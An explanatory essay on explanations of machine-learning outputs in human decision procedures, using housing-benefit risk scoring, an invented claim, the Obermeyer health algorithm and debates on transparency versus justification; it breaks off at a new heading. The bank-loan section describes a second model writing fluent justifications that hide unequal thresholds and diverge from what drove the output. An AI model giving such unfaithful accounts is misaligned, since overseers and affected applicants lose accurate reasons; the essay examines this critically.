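# Explanations of machine learning outputs in human decision procedures: transparency, justification and accountability

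## How a model's output becomes a decision

An explanation of a machine learning output is information about why a model gave that output, or about how the model works in general. A machine learning model is a program that derives its rule from past examples. For instance, a bank supplies records of earlier loans and who repaid them, and training software adjusts the model until its estimates fit those records. Given the facts about a new applicant (the inputs, or features), the model returns a number, such as a 12% chance of default. Many models combine their inputs in ways that even their builders cannot follow by reading the model. The field of explainable AI (XAI) develops methods for describing what such models do.

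When a model estimates that a loan applicant has a 12% chance of default, somebody still has to decide what chance is too high, whether a person looks at the case before the answer goes out, what the applicant is told and who can reverse the result. The estimate alone does not decide the application or give a reason to refuse it. "Decision procedure" covers this whole sequence, from the model's output through human judgement, stated reasons and notice to review and audit. Explanations can be used at several points in it.

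### The steps of a decision procedure

*Reviewable Automated Decision-Making* (Cobbe, Lee and Singh, 2021) divides such a procedure into four stages: commissioning the system, building the model, making decisions with it, and investigating it afterwards. Within those stages it lists twelve steps, some of which (procurement, data cleaning) are far from any one person's case. The eight steps below are closer to the individual decision. Most of the examples come from housing benefit, a British payment that helps people on low incomes with their rent. Local councils run it, and the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) sends each council a monthly risk score for every claim, under a scheme set out in its circular *A5/2020* (2020).

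1. The organisation chooses what to predict. It rarely has data on the very thing it cares about, so it picks a proxy, a measured variable that stands in for that thing; Cobbe and colleagues mention grade point average as a proxy for a student's success. DWP's model estimates the probability that a claimant's circumstances have changed, which is not the probability of fraud. In a later set of answers for councils, DWP's *Appendix A* (2021), the department explains that it built the model on reductions in benefit and left increases out, because it estimates that undetected reductions are far larger.

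2. The model produces an output for each case. DWP's version takes eleven characteristics of a claim, among them the claimant's age, savings and type of tenancy, and puts them through logistic equations (which yield a probability between 0 and 1) and linear ones (which yield a sum of money).

3. A threshold or recommendation turns the output into a proposed action, such as approve, refuse or refer. DWP ranks all claims and marks the 400,000 highest scores in the country for review, which is also the number of reviews it had money for that year. Whether a claim falls above the line therefore depends on the budget and on everybody else's claims as well as on its own score.

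4. A person exercises judgement, or nobody does and the threshold decides. Under the DWP scheme the claimant supplies all details and evidence again, and a council officer checks them and recalculates the award. Maxwell and Dumas, in a report for the Centre on Regulation in Europe, CERRE's *Meaningful XAI Based on User-Centric Design Methodology* (2023), call this arrangement "human in the loop": someone checks each output before anything happens. With a "human on the loop", someone watches a running system and can stop it.

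5. The organisation records the decision and its reasons. Councils enter a code for each review: 1 for an increase or an earlier underpayment, 2 for a decrease or an earlier overpayment, 3 for no change. A code is a thin record. If a claimant never returns the form and the council ends the claim, DWP has the council enter code 2 as well.

6. The organisation notifies the affected person. Some notice comes before the decision: on its page *Housing Benefit Accuracy*, Runnymede Borough Council tells people who have received a review form that a risk model estimated the probability of a change in their circumstances.

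7. The affected person may contest the decision, that is, challenge it before someone who can change it. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, advises organisations in *What goes into an explanation?* to tell people whom to contact for a human review, how long it will take and what the reviewer will consider.

8. Auditors, from inside the organisation or outside it, check the system or a large batch of its decisions. They need records of what happened in practice, because, as Cobbe and colleagues point out, daily work tends to depart from the written workflow. The same records serve accountability, an actor's duty to explain and justify its conduct to a body that can impose consequences.

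Not every procedure has all eight steps, and a procedure can return to an earlier step. For example, an audit may lead the organisation to reconsider what to predict.

### Kinds of explanation

Suppose a bank refuses a loan because its model estimates the applicant's chance of default at 60%. A feature attribution divides that output among the inputs. SHAP, a widely used method, does this with a formula from game theory that averages each input's effect over the possible orders of adding the inputs. Suppose the model's average estimate over all applicants is 20%. If the software gives the model only this applicant's income and fills in the rest with typical values, the estimate is 30%. With only her missed payments it is 40%, and with both it is 60%. Income adds 10 points if it is counted before missed payments and 20 if it is counted after, so its attribution is the average, 15. Missed payments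 add 20 or 30 points, so their attribution is 25. The two attributions sum to 40, the gap between 20% and 60%. Dozens of inputs can be ordered in an enormous number of ways, so the software usually approximates the average.

A counterfactual explanation describes a change in the inputs that would have changed the output, for example, "with an income £3,000 higher, you would have got the loan." Software finds it by searching for a small change that moves the case across the decision threshold. There may be several such changes, and one fewer missed payment might also have been enough. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, discuss using these explanations to understand a decision, contest it, and alter future decisions.

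The bank can also show similar cases. *AI Explainability 360* (2021) describes IBM's web demonstration, in which a loan officer assessing an applicant sees past customers who resembled the applicant and whether they repaid. The software highlights the values in their records that match the applicant's.

An inherently interpretable model needs no separate explanation, since a person can read it directly. A small decision tree might have three rules: refuse applicants with two or more missed payments, refer any others with an income under £18,000 to an officer, and approve the rest. Anyone with the applicant's form can follow these rules to the decision by hand.

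Finally, a language model, which generates text from a prompt, can write the explanation. Given the applicant's file and the 60% score, it might write, "We declined this application because of two recent missed payments and a low income relative to the loan." The model generates plausible text, which may or may not match what drove the score. Researchers call an explanation faithful when it correctly reports what produced the output.

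*One Explanation Does Not Fit All* (Arya, Bellamy and colleagues, 2019) defines two distinctions that apply across these kinds of explanation. The first is between local explanations, which concern one prediction, and global explanations, which describe the behaviour of the whole model. The second is between explanations built into the model, as in a decision tree, and post hoc explanations, which come from a second method applied to the model after training.

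Attributions, counterfactuals and similar cases are usually local and post hoc. A small decision tree is a built-in explanation that works at both levels, with the full tree as the global explanation and one applicant's path through it as the local one. Explanations can also be global and post hoc, as when a developer trains a simple "surrogate" model to imitate a complex one and then reads the surrogate. Text explanations are harder to classify. They are post hoc when a separate language model writes them after the score exists, but some models generate a prediction and a rationale together. Arya and colleagues call these models self-explaining, and add that a person may not be able to read such a model.

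An organisation can explain the procedure around a model as well as the model itself. The ICO separates outcome-based explanations, which cover a particular result, from process-based explanations, which cover how the organisation designed and governs the system. Leslie (2019), in *Understanding artificial intelligence ethics and safety*, similarly distinguishes outcome transparency from process transparency, and treats both as ways to make a project justifiable. However, transparency is openness to inspection, while justification consists of the reasons why a decision is right.

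### Four users and their questions

A decision-maker, such as a loan officer or a doctor, has to decide whether to follow the model's output in a particular case, often with little time. The same person needs different information when first learning about the system. In an example from *Human-Centered Explainable AI (XAI)* (2021), a doctor wants an overview of a risk-assessment tool during training, and an explanation of its assessment of a particular patient when treating that patient.

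A person affected by a decision asks why it came out as it did, whether it is correct, and what would change it. Maxwell and Dumas also count businesses and bodies that act for many individuals, such as trade unions, among those affected. People who contest a decision usually have more time to study an explanation than the official who made the decision, but they often know less about the system.

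A reviewer is anyone who checks the decision or the system afterwards, such as a judge, an appeal panel, a regulator, an auditor or the organisation's own complaints team. The reviewer asks whether the decision, or a series of decisions, followed the applicable rules, and whether the record confirms this.

Developers ask where the model goes wrong and how to improve it. CERRE's report notes that XAI research developed mainly around their needs, and that many of its techniques assume a background in mathematics or computer science.

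The division into four groups is a simplification. *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (2025) adds managers, who use explanations to justify a system's outputs to customers and clients, and notes that the formality regulators and auditors look for may conflict with the simplicity end-users want.

### An invented example: the Pryor claim

The claimant, council, model and figures in this example are invented. Its outline borrows from the DWP scheme, but the council runs its own model and reviews every claim above a fixed score, whereas DWP scores claims centrally and marks the highest 400,000 in the country. The council's model also uses machine learning, while DWP's statistical risk model, according to a press report in the AI Incident Database, does not.

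Joan Pryor is 71, rents a flat from a private landlord and cleans at a school part-time. Her adult son lives with her. Eastmere Council pays her £134 a week in housing benefit. The council's model, trained on the results of past reviews, estimates the probability that a full review would find a change that reduces the award. Eastmere reviews every claim that scores 60% or more. Pryor's claim scores 71%, and the caseworker who opens it sees this list:

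| Input | On file | Contribution (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Average over all claims | | 22 |
| Earnings figure | unchanged for 19 months | +21 |
| Weekly award | £134 | +13 |
| Other adults in the home | one | +11 |
| Tenancy | private | +9 |
| Savings | £2,100 | −3 |
| All other inputs | | −2 |
| Score | | 71 |

The caseworker wants to know whether the award is wrong and where to look. The list is some help with where to look. An earnings figure that nobody has updated for 19 months is worth checking, and so is the son's presence in the flat. The size of the award and the type of tenancy together add 22 points to the score, but they give the caseworker nothing to investigate because the council already knows both are correct. The list contains no evidence of whether Pryor's earnings have changed, so the caseworker has to ask for payslips to find out.

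The payslips cover the last ten weeks and average £128 a week, against £96 on file. The son still lives there, as recorded. Under the rules in this example the award falls by 65p for each extra pound of earnings, so the additional £32 takes off £20.80 a week. Pryor receives this letter:

> We have reviewed your Housing Benefit. From 4 May your award goes down from £134.00 to £113.20 a week, because your earnings have gone up from £96 to £128 a week. We also paid you £208.00 too much over the last ten weeks and will ask you to pay it back. A computer model picked your claim for review, and a member of our staff made the decision. If you think we are wrong, you can write to the Benefits Review Team within one month and send any evidence you have.

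Pryor thinks the council is wrong. For those ten weeks she covered the shifts of a colleague who was ill. The colleague is now back, and Pryor's pay has returned to £96. She needs to know which earnings the council counted, over what period, and how to get the figure corrected. If the council had enclosed the attribution list, she would have learned that renting privately added nine points to a score. The list doesn't include the £128 or the 65p rule. The line about the old earnings figure would have explained why the council looked at her claim, but not why it cut her money.

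A counterfactual about the score has the same limit. "If we had updated your earnings figure within the past year, your score would have been 48%" explains why the model flagged her. But she can use the counterfactual "if your earnings are £96 a week, your award is £134", which comes from the benefit rules alone.

She appeals. The appeal body's file contains the score with its date, the model version and inputs, the attribution list as the caseworker saw it, the review form, the payslips, the calculation, an outcome code of 2 and a copy of the letter. To decide the appeal, the members read the payslips and the calculation and look for a note showing that the caseworker asked whether the extra hours would last, but the file has no such note. The score would matter more to a different complaint, such as one that Eastmere flags private tenants too often. To test that complaint, an auditor would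 need the scores and review outcomes of thousands of claims. A developer would need the same data to check whether old earnings figures are associated with wrong awards.

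## What separates transparency, explanation and justification

Eastmere Council's reason for cutting Joan Pryor's award came from her payslips and the benefit rules, and the attribution list added nothing to it. An accurate explanation of an output can therefore fail to justify the decision. Transparency is different from both explanation and justification.

Transparency, explanation and justification can each exist without the other two. Transparency is openness to inspection, and an explanation is information about a model or its output. A justification shows why a decision, or the use of a system, is right by the standards that apply to it, such as benefit law or a bank's lending policy.

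A lender could publish its neural network in full, including millions of weights (the numbers that training adjusts). Anyone could then inspect the model, but nobody could tell from the weights why it gave one applicant a 60% chance of default, or whether the lender should refuse people at that level. *Explaining Explanations in AI* (Mittelstadt, Russell and Wachter, 2019) uses "transparent" more strictly, for a model that a person can comprehend as a whole. A model with the single rule "refuse everyone born in March" would be transparent even in this sense, but the rule would still be unjustified.

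Another lender keeps its model secret. Its software tries altered versions of a refused application and finds that the applicant would have got the loan at an address two streets away. She now has a true explanation of her result, but she cannot inspect the model, and nobody has told her why an address should count. Babic and Cohen (2023), in *The Algorithmic Explainability 'Bait and Switch'*, argue that explainable AI is of very little value to legislators who want transparency. They prefer interpretable models where appropriate, and accept that these may be less accurate. Mittelstadt and colleagues compare the simplified models that explainable AI researchers build to Newtonian physics, which works for most everyday engineering but fails at very large and very small scales. An expert who knows where a simplified model is inaccurate can use it to predict what the complex model will do, but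 it can mislead a lay person who takes it for a description of the whole model.

Suppose Eastmere Council had bought its risk model from a company that discloses nothing about it. If the caseworker finds payslips showing a lasting rise in earnings and applies the 65p rule correctly, the reduction is right under the benefit rules, even though nobody at the council can say why the model picked the claim. Some writers go much further and claim that justification makes transparency unnecessary.

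### Motivating and normative reasons

Philosophers distinguish motivating reasons from normative reasons. A motivating reason is what moved somebody to act, and it helps explain the act. A normative reason counts in favour of an act and helps make it right, whether or not anybody acted on it.

A loan officer might refuse an applicant because he dislikes the man's accent, when the applicant also has no income and the bank's policy is to refuse people without one. The accent is the officer's motivating reason, and the missing income is a normative reason for the refusal. A letter citing the income would justify the refusal under the policy but misreport the officer's actual reason. Conversely, an honest officer who relies on a mistyped income figure can report exactly why she refused a loan, and the refusal will still be wrong.

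A machine learning model has no motives, so the first sense applies to it only by analogy. In *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2018) separate reasons, which belong to the person who acts, from causes such as unconscious motives, culture and surroundings. A model's output has only causes. If two missed payments raise an applicant's risk score, a faithful explanation lists them as a cause. When an officer refuses the loan because of the score, the score becomes part of the officer's motivating reason. Neither the cause of the score nor the officer's reason shows that missed payments should count or that the refusal is right.

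### Four questions

People can ask how something came about, or why it is right, about a single case or about the whole system. This gives four questions:

| | How it came about | Why it is right |
|---|---|---|
| One case | Why did the model give this output? | Why is this decision right? |
| The whole system | How does the system work? | Why is it right to use this system at all? |

In the Pryor claim, the attribution list explains the output, and the payslips and the 65p rule bear on whether the decision is right. To explain how the system works, Eastmere would describe the past reviews that trained the model, the 60% threshold and the caseworker's check. To defend using the system at all, it would have to show, for example, that the model finds more wrong awards than random checks would at the same cost, and that one group of claimants doesn't face an unfair share of the reviews.

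Whether a system is defensible is a separate question from whether a particular decision is correct. A council that reviewed only immigrants' claims would have an indefensible system, even though some reviews would uncover real overpayments and lead to correct decisions. A well-designed system will also get some cases wrong.

### Why seeing a rule is not enough to judge it

In *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines*, Selbst and Barocas (2018) examine the step from understanding how a model works to judging whether its rule is defensible. They distinguish two properties that critics of machine learning often confuse. A model is inscrutable when its rules are so numerous, complex and interdependent that nobody can work through them in practice. It is nonintuitive when people can see the rule but cannot make sense of the statistical relationship behind it.

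A model's inscrutability depends partly on its mathematical form. A model is easier to follow if its output changes at a steady rate with each input (linearity), always in the same direction (monotonicity) and without sudden jumps (continuity), and if it has few inputs (low dimensionality). Under Selbst and Barocas's minimum test, a person understands a model if they can run it in their head and predict its output. Someone can pass this test without knowing why the model uses the rules it does.

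Suppose a lender's model learns that people who apply between 2 and 5 a.m. default twice as often as others, and the lender refuses them. Anyone can understand this rule. One reader may think of reckless gamblers and accept it, while another thinks of nurses on night shifts and objects, but neither has any evidence. Both would probably have accepted a rule about missed payments at once, because it is easy to see why people who miss payments might default. According to Selbst and Barocas, people normally rely on intuition in this way to judge a rule that has been described to them, usually without noticing. Intuition can identify rules that are obviously good or bad, but it is little help with real patterns that seem strange, and much of the value of machine learning comes from finding such patterns.

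Some critics would let models use only causal relationships. Selbst and Barocas reply that the causes of human behaviour can be just as hard to make sense of. A person's action may depend on mood, sleep, food and many other things, and careful experiments can reveal causes as unexpected as any correlation. A developer can instead restrict a model to inputs with an evident connection to the outcome. This makes its rules easier to judge, but Selbst and Barocas warn against treating intuitiveness as an end in itself, because there are other ways to find out whether a rule is sound.

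They propose doing this through documentation of how the developers built the model, including the options they considered and rejected and the constraints that shaped their choices. An inspector cannot recover this information from the finished model. In the example, the lender's file might show whether the night-time pattern held in a second year's data, how much accuracy the model lost without it, and which applicants the rule excluded. If the model predicts as well without the time of day, the lender has no good reason to keep using that variable.

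Selbst and Barocas argue that existing laws on explaining automated decisions deal almost entirely with inscrutability. A lender could comply with these laws without showing that its decision rule is defensible. Selbst and Barocas claim only that evidence of care and thought can sometimes justify a model. This caution is warranted because a careful team can pursue a bad aim, and its records are useful only to people who can obtain them.

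### What system-level reasons must contain

In *Transparency as design publicity*, Loi, Ferrario and Viganò (2020) specify what an organisation should publish about a whole system. The organisation should state the system's goal and for whom it is valuable (value transparency), and how it turned that goal into something a computer can measure (translation transparency). It should also report how far the system achieves the goal, with the tests and data behind that claim (performance transparency).

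Eastmere would have to say whether its goal is correct awards or lower spending. If the stated goal is correct awards, the translation is faulty, because a model that predicts only reductions does not help find claimants the council underpays. If the goal is lower spending, the translation fits, but the public can then object to the goal. Loi and colleagues add that the system's designers and the organisation that uses it should have the same goal. When they don't, the system does not respond to the reasons of the people who are supposed to control it.

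Loi and colleagues contrast design publicity, which is meant for the public or a regulator acting for it, with explanations of single decisions. Someone who receives a counterfactual explanation has to assume that the features it mentions ought to count. Many properties that make a model fair or unfair, such as the share of errors that falls on each group, also appear only over many cases. For instance, a model may discriminate by race through ZIP codes without having race as an input, so no counterfactual will mention race. A counterfactual may also make a fair model look unfair by showing that an applicant of another race would have got the loan, when the developers included race to make the model's predictions fairer.

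Loi and colleagues also draw a conclusion from the political philosopher John Rawls's idea of procedural justice. They hold that if a model serves a justifiable goal to a justifiable degree, and the organisation uses it consistently, all the resulting decisions are justified, including those based on wrong predictions. This is plausible for a loan. A bank that refuses someone who would have repaid has made a prediction error, but no rule entitled that person to the money. It is much less plausible for housing benefit, where the law fixes the correct award for each claimant, so Pryor can say that her own award is wrong however good Eastmere's system is.

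Smart and Kasirzadeh (2024) argue in *Beyond Model Interpretability* that explaining a system also requires looking outside it. A socio-structural explanation describes how social structures helped produce a model's outputs. Following the philosopher Iris Marion Young, they define social structures as the rules, routines, resources and physical surroundings that open some options to people and close others. They borrow an example from the philosopher Alan Garfinkel, in which a teacher decides in advance to give one A, 24 Bs and 25 Cs, and Mary gets the A. The fact that she wrote an original and thoughtful final does not explain her grade, because several students might have done so. She got the A because her paper was the best and the teacher had allowed only one A.

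Smart and Kasirzadeh use an invented hiring model to show what attributions can leave out. The model ranks a man above a woman, and an attribution method traces the difference to his ten years of leadership experience against her seven. The company's auditors then find that 85% of the executives in the training data were men, and that the model deducts 0.1 points for each year of a career gap longer than six months. Among the candidates, 40% of the women have such gaps, averaging 2.5 years, compared with 10% of the men, averaging one year. Averaged over all candidates of each sex, the deduction is 0.10 points for women and 0.01 for men. The attributions are accurate, but they don't explain why women have more gaps, which Smart and Kasirzadeh trace to the expectation that women will do most of the childcare. With that information, the company could cap what continuous experience adds to a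 score, or have a person check every candidate whom the model marks down mainly for a gap.

Smart and Kasirzadeh admit that socio-structural explanations require sociological expertise and are not useful everywhere. These explanations concern how the outputs came about, so concluding that the company should change the model requires an added normative premise, for instance that time spent raising children should not count against a candidate.

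### The health-care algorithm

A well-known case can be used to test these distinctions. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (2019), Obermeyer and colleagues examined an algorithm that hospitals in the United States used to decide which patients should get scarce extra care. The hospitals wanted to find the patients with the greatest health needs, but the algorithm predicted health-care costs as a proxy for need.

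In Smart and Kasirzadeh's account of the study, Obermeyer and colleagues found that Black patients were considerably sicker than White patients with the same risk score, and had more signs of uncontrolled illness. The researchers also found that care for Black patients cost an average of $1,800 less per year than care for White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. As a result, Black patients had to be much sicker than White patients before the algorithm put them forward for extra help.

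The figures in this example are invented, except for the $1,800 difference in cost between the two patients. Both patients have the same four chronic conditions. Care costs $8,000 a year for the first and $6,200 for the second, who has trouble getting appointments. If the programme admits everyone with a predicted cost above $7,000, a model that predicts both costs perfectly admits the first patient and leaves out the second. Making the model more accurate would not help her, because its prediction of her cost is already correct.

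Once the researchers knew what the algorithm predicted and could compare its scores with data on patients' health, they could trace the bias to the choice to predict cost. An explanation of a single score would not have been enough. Smart and Kasirzadeh expect that a feature attribution would have given a large weight to past costs, which is accurate and looks sensible because sick people tend to cost more. Publishing the whole model without the health data would not have helped either, because a reader could have followed every step from past costs to predicted costs and found no error.

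Transparency also did not show why the costs differed. In Smart and Kasirzadeh's socio-structural explanation, Black patients cost less because of exclusion, poor access to care and underinvestment in their communities, not because they were healthier. More billing records from the same health system would not correct the algorithm because they would contain the same gap, so Obermeyer and colleagues called for developers to use new labels and train the algorithm to predict something closer to health itself.

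Whether cost was the wrong thing to predict depends on the purpose. An insurer that wants to know next year's spending has good reason to predict cost, and the same algorithm with the same explanations might serve it well. For a hospital that wants to find the sickest patients, cost is a poor proxy. Design publicity would have disclosed both the goal (need) and the measure chosen to represent it (cost), so an outsider could have questioned that choice. It would have been less useful if the hospital had reported performance only as accuracy in predicting cost, so the choice of what to measure performance against also needs a justification.

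### The dispute over a double standard

People also make decisions for reasons that nobody can inspect, and philosophers disagree about whether machines should have to meet a higher standard. Zerilli and colleagues think that in general they should not. They support a right to an explanation of algorithmic decisions, and their objection is to explanations that have to reach into a model's inner workings. Their argument has four main premises:

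1. Human decisions are opaque too. People act on hunches, misjudge their own motives and invent reasons afterwards. Judges sometimes settle on a fair outcome first and then search for a precedent to support it, and appeal courts rarely disturb their findings on whether a witness is credible.
2. From people, we accept practical reasons, which refer to beliefs and aims. "Mary stayed in because she is saving for a house" explains her evening well enough without a description of her brain. The philosopher Daniel Dennett calls this way of explaining behaviour the intentional stance, and he contrasts it with the design stance, which refers to how a thing's parts work together.
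3. Decision tools do work that people would otherwise do by practical reasoning, and software can produce explanations at a similar level. An insurer can tell a driver which factors raised her estimated risk, or that she would have got the cheapest rate had she done less of her driving at night.
4. The standard of transparency should depend on the stakes of a decision and not on who or what makes it.

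Zerilli and colleagues also object to the effects of a double standard. In 2018 a House of Lords committee said that systems with a substantial effect on people's lives should be able to generate full explanations of their decisions, even if this meant delaying the use of neural networks. Zerilli and colleagues fear that such a policy would keep the best tools out of the fields that have most to gain from them. The Psychologist reports on researchers who similarly argue that we "delude ourselves" about how well we understand human decision-makers, and that stricter standards for more accurate algorithms may harm social welfare. A contributor to Verfassungsblog, a blog on constitutional law, argues for keeping the human standard on the legal grounds that the public agency stays fully responsible for its decision and people can question it in ordinary language.

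Zerilli and colleagues make an exception for machines that become much more accurate and less discriminatory than people. Stricter rules for those machines would probably be justified, to get the best out of them. But they reject the argument that algorithms need stricter rules because they affect more people. They point out that a supreme court's ruling binds a whole country, and that high stakes call for high standards from a court as well.

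The third premise is open to doubt. A judge's stated reasons may not be what moved her, but they cite laws and facts, so an appeal court can check whether they support the judgment. They can therefore be normative reasons for the judgment even if they were not her motivating reasons. The driver's list of factors only explains what raised her estimated risk. To meet the standard that applies to a judge, the insurer must also show why night driving ought to raise her premium.

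*Algorithmic and human decision making* (Günther and Kasirzadeh, 2021) defends a double standard with two arguments. The first starts from the crash of Lion Air Flight 610, a Boeing 737 Max, which killed 189 people. The aircraft's stability software relied heavily on one sensor, which malfunctioned and sent a wrong signal about the plane's angle, and the software pushed the nose down. In terms of the intentional stance, the system "believed" that the plane was climbing and "decided" to correct it. This description omits the fact that investigators most need, that the designers had let a single faulty sensor bring down the plane.

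Günther and Kasirzadeh get from this case to a double standard by adding that important decisions should be as transparent as is reasonably feasible, which they believe Zerilli and colleagues accept. Engineers can often describe how an algorithm works in far more detail than anybody can describe a brain. People also design algorithms and can change them, so they bear more responsibility for what an algorithm does than for what another person decides. The higher standard for algorithms is therefore the default, though other considerations can override it, such as the risk of blocking a powerful tool that would lead to a breakthrough.

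The crash shows convincingly that explanations of a system's design are sometimes necessary, but it is weaker evidence about what a bank should tell someone whose loan application it has refused. The investigators were asking how the system works, while Zerilli and colleagues are mostly concerned with explanations of single decisions. Zerilli and colleagues also want independent reviews and regular monitoring of both people and machines wherever the stakes are high. Much of the disagreement is about which of the four questions an explanation has to answer.

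The second argument concerns what Günther and Kasirzadeh call proper black boxes. They imagine a neural network that recognises dogs from 1,200 inputs, each giving the colour of a pixel. Inside the network, one decisive quantity is calculated by multiplying and dividing powers of several pixel values. No everyday belief corresponds to this quantity, so nobody can say what the network "believes" about dogs. A second program could offer an approximation in ordinary words, but nobody could verify that it is faithful without knowing what the quantity means. Günther and Kasirzadeh conclude that such systems can be explained only at the level of design.

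This objection is stronger for some uses than for others. A network that reads medical scans works from pixels, much like the one in their example. In credit and similar fields, as Selbst and Barocas note, experts usually choose inputs such as length of employment by hand, so an explanation can at least name things the applicant recognises.

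## Whether justification can replace transparency

Some writers think that justification makes transparency unnecessary. They start from the facts that make a decision correct, which they call correct-making features. For a medical treatment, these include the patient's priorities and the evidence about the likely outcome. For stacking containers in a shipyard, they are weights and schedules, which have no moral content. These writers call an algorithm justifiable if it helps people understand through these features why a decision is correct.

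Proof that a decision-maker is usually right does not help people understand a particular decision. A prisoner who is refused parole wants to know why he is still dangerous, and hearing that the psychiatrist's predictions are extremely reliable would not tell him. How much a person has to understand depends on their role. A patient may only need to see how a treatment fits her priorities and can take the doctor's word for the medical forecast, but the doctor has to know the evidence behind it.

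Defenders of justifiability propose a system of two models. The first is a black box that recommends a decision to a person, who can accept or reject it. The second has trained on the subject in question and on moral philosophy. It takes the recommendation as its input and generates an argument that the recommendation is correct. The argument does not have to match the way the first model arrived at its output. The case for preferring such a system to a transparent one goes like this:

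1. People want transparency for the sake of fair procedure, planning (knowing what to do to get a better result), challenging decisions, and trust.
2. Each of these purposes depends on understanding why a decision is correct, or on finding out that it isn't. For example, a challenge ought to succeed only if the decision fails to meet the standards that apply to it.
3. Transparency mostly reveals proxies, such as the predicted costs in the health-care algorithm. Somebody who learns which proxies a model uses still has to work out what they stand for.
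4. The second model can supply the correct-making features directly.
5. A justifiable system therefore leaves people with no reason to demand that the model's inner workings be open to inspection.

The purposes in the first step do not include repair, although developers may need to know how a model works to fix it. Two invented cases, one about a cancer patient and one about a bank loan, test the other steps.

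### Dave's treatment

Dave has late-stage cancer and a few months to live. Chemotherapy and radiotherapy could give him a few more years, with some possibility of remission. They would also take away his appetite, make him nauseous and cause blisters and ulcers on his mouth and tongue. Food is central to Dave's culture, and he sees little point in living if he can't enjoy the food he likes with his community. Palliative care, which relieves symptoms without trying to cure the disease, therefore fits his values better, but he does not see this clearly.

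Dave's physician, Susan, is inclined to recommend chemotherapy. She and Dave consult a decision-support system, which recommends palliative care, partly because of his ethnicity.

An accurate explanation of the output would show them that Dave's ethnicity affected it. They might well reject the recommendation for that reason, and Dave would then get the wrong treatment. Ethnicity affected the output because it correlates with things that do matter, such as his preferences and his susceptibility to side effects. An argument about food would be more useful to Susan. She typed Dave's background into the notes herself, but when she weighed the treatments, she treated the mouth sores as a moderate drawback, outweighed by a longer life, and overlooked what they would mean to him.

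Some philosophers would say that Susan needs neither the explanation nor the argument. *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability* (Buijsman, 2026) reports that Juan Durán and Karin Jongsma think doctors are justified in trusting a recommendation if it comes from a reliable system. Their standard of reliability requires more than a good test score. A program that predicts criminality from faces could do well on a test and still fail their standard, because experts know that the shape of a face doesn't indicate criminality.

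Comparing two systems sharpens this objection. System A is right 99% of the time and gives no reasons, while system B is right 80% of the time and gives an argument with each answer. If they disagree, it seems a doctor should follow A. Defenders of justifiability reply that this depends on B's argument. Suppose A recommends penicillin and B advises against it, citing a penicillin allergy that a nurse recorded last week. Once the doctor finds the allergy in the patient's file, A's 99% record no longer matters, because this is evidently one of the cases A gets wrong.

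The reply is sound, but its defenders also claim that reliability alone leaves Susan without guidance, which is too strong. Suppose that one of two treatments is always correct, that the system picks it in 95% of cases and Susan in 80%, and that their errors are independent. They will disagree in 23 cases out of 100, and the system will be right in 19 of those. Its reliability therefore gives Susan good reason to doubt her own judgement when they disagree. It does not help her recognise the four cases in which she is right, but a good argument might.

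Another problem with the case is that the system has a record of Dave's background but not of his wishes, so a second model's statement that "Dave cares about food" is a guess based on his ethnic group. The guess is right about Dave, but another patient from the same community might want every extra month he can get. If Susan asks Dave what he wants, his answer justifies the treatment, and the model's argument is useful because it prompted her to ask. An attribution that listed ethnicity might also have prompted her to ask, though less directly.

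### The bank loan

Sam, who is black, applies for a loan with a credit score of 680. The bank's first model recommends refusing black applicants more often than similar white applicants. The second model justifies Sam's refusal by citing his income bracket and a credit score below 720. The bank typically refuses similar white applicants only when their scores are as low as 660. Either threshold would be reasonable if the bank applied it to everybody, since banks can differ in how much risk they accept. The banker sees one application at a time and does not remember the reasons given in earlier ones, so she agrees with each recommendation and never notices the different thresholds.

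So plausible reasons can hide unequal treatment. Defenders of justifiability accept that the bank is treating Sam unfairly, but they deny that making the model transparent is the remedy. The stricter standard for black applicants is visible only across many decisions, and an explanation of Sam's result covers just one.

They add that a fully readable model would not settle the matter either, because even a fair model might use race. Past injustice has affected the income, wealth and investments of black Americans in ways an application form does not fully capture. Including race, or a stand-in such as an area code, may therefore make estimates of repayment more accurate. They call such a model procedurally fair, though its results may still be unjust, and compare it to charging women less for car insurance because they drive more safely. Many people would reject that comparison. Even if it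 holds, it shows only that the presence of race in a model does not prove unfairness, and finding race there would still help an auditor decide where to look for it.

The proposed remedy is external monitoring, in which auditors would regularly check whether the justifications for different decisions are consistent. The bank would also have to be open about its training data and about validation, the tests that show how well the model performs on new cases. This brings back transparency at the level of the system, since an auditor who examines the data, the tests and many decisions is inspecting how the procedure works. The argument therefore supports a narrower conclusion, that the model's inner workings can stay undisclosed if the procedure around it is open to inspection.

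Checking the justifications for consistency would expose the bank in this case, because Sam's letter cites a threshold of 720 and the file of a white applicant with the same income shows an approval at 680. But the second model might instead have written that Sam had been in his job for only two years and that the white applicant was a long-standing customer. Two applicants rarely match in every respect, so a fluent model can nearly always find a difference that sounds like a legitimate reason. An auditor could instead compare the results of hundreds of similar applicants, or resubmit Sam's application with only his race changed. Neither test requires access to the model's inner workings, but both are ways of finding out what actually drove the output, which cannot be learned from the stated reasons.

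Defenders of justifiability also reply that fairness depends on the banker's procedure, not the model's. In a variant of the case, a banker without software refuses Shyam, an Indian man with a score of 680, because she refuses everyone in his position who scores below 700. This seems fair. Now suppose she has software that recommends the same decisions for the same stated reasons, but secretly uses a threshold of 710 for Indian applicants. By chance, no Indian applicant has scored between 700 and 710. The banker has made the same decisions for the same reasons as before, so on this view her procedure is still fair. If an Indian applicant with a score of 705 applied, the justification would include either his true score, which she would see was high enough, or a false score that didn't match his file.

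The past decisions in this variant may well be fair, but the procedure stays fair only if the banker catches the error when that applicant arrives. A bank that knew about the second threshold would have good reason to remove it before then, but it can't learn about the threshold from the justifications.

Planning raises a similar problem. Learning the model's real rule might not help Sam, because he cannot change his race and can hardly raise his income quickly enough to make up for it. He can at least act on reasonable standards, by keeping up his credit score and finding work that pays enough. Babic and Cohen object that if a justification departs from the model's real grounds, it misleads people about how to change the model's output. The reply is that Sam only needs to change the banker's decision. This works if the banker overrules the model whenever the argument for its output is poor,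 but not if she follows the model out of habit.

### Convincing arguments for wrong answers

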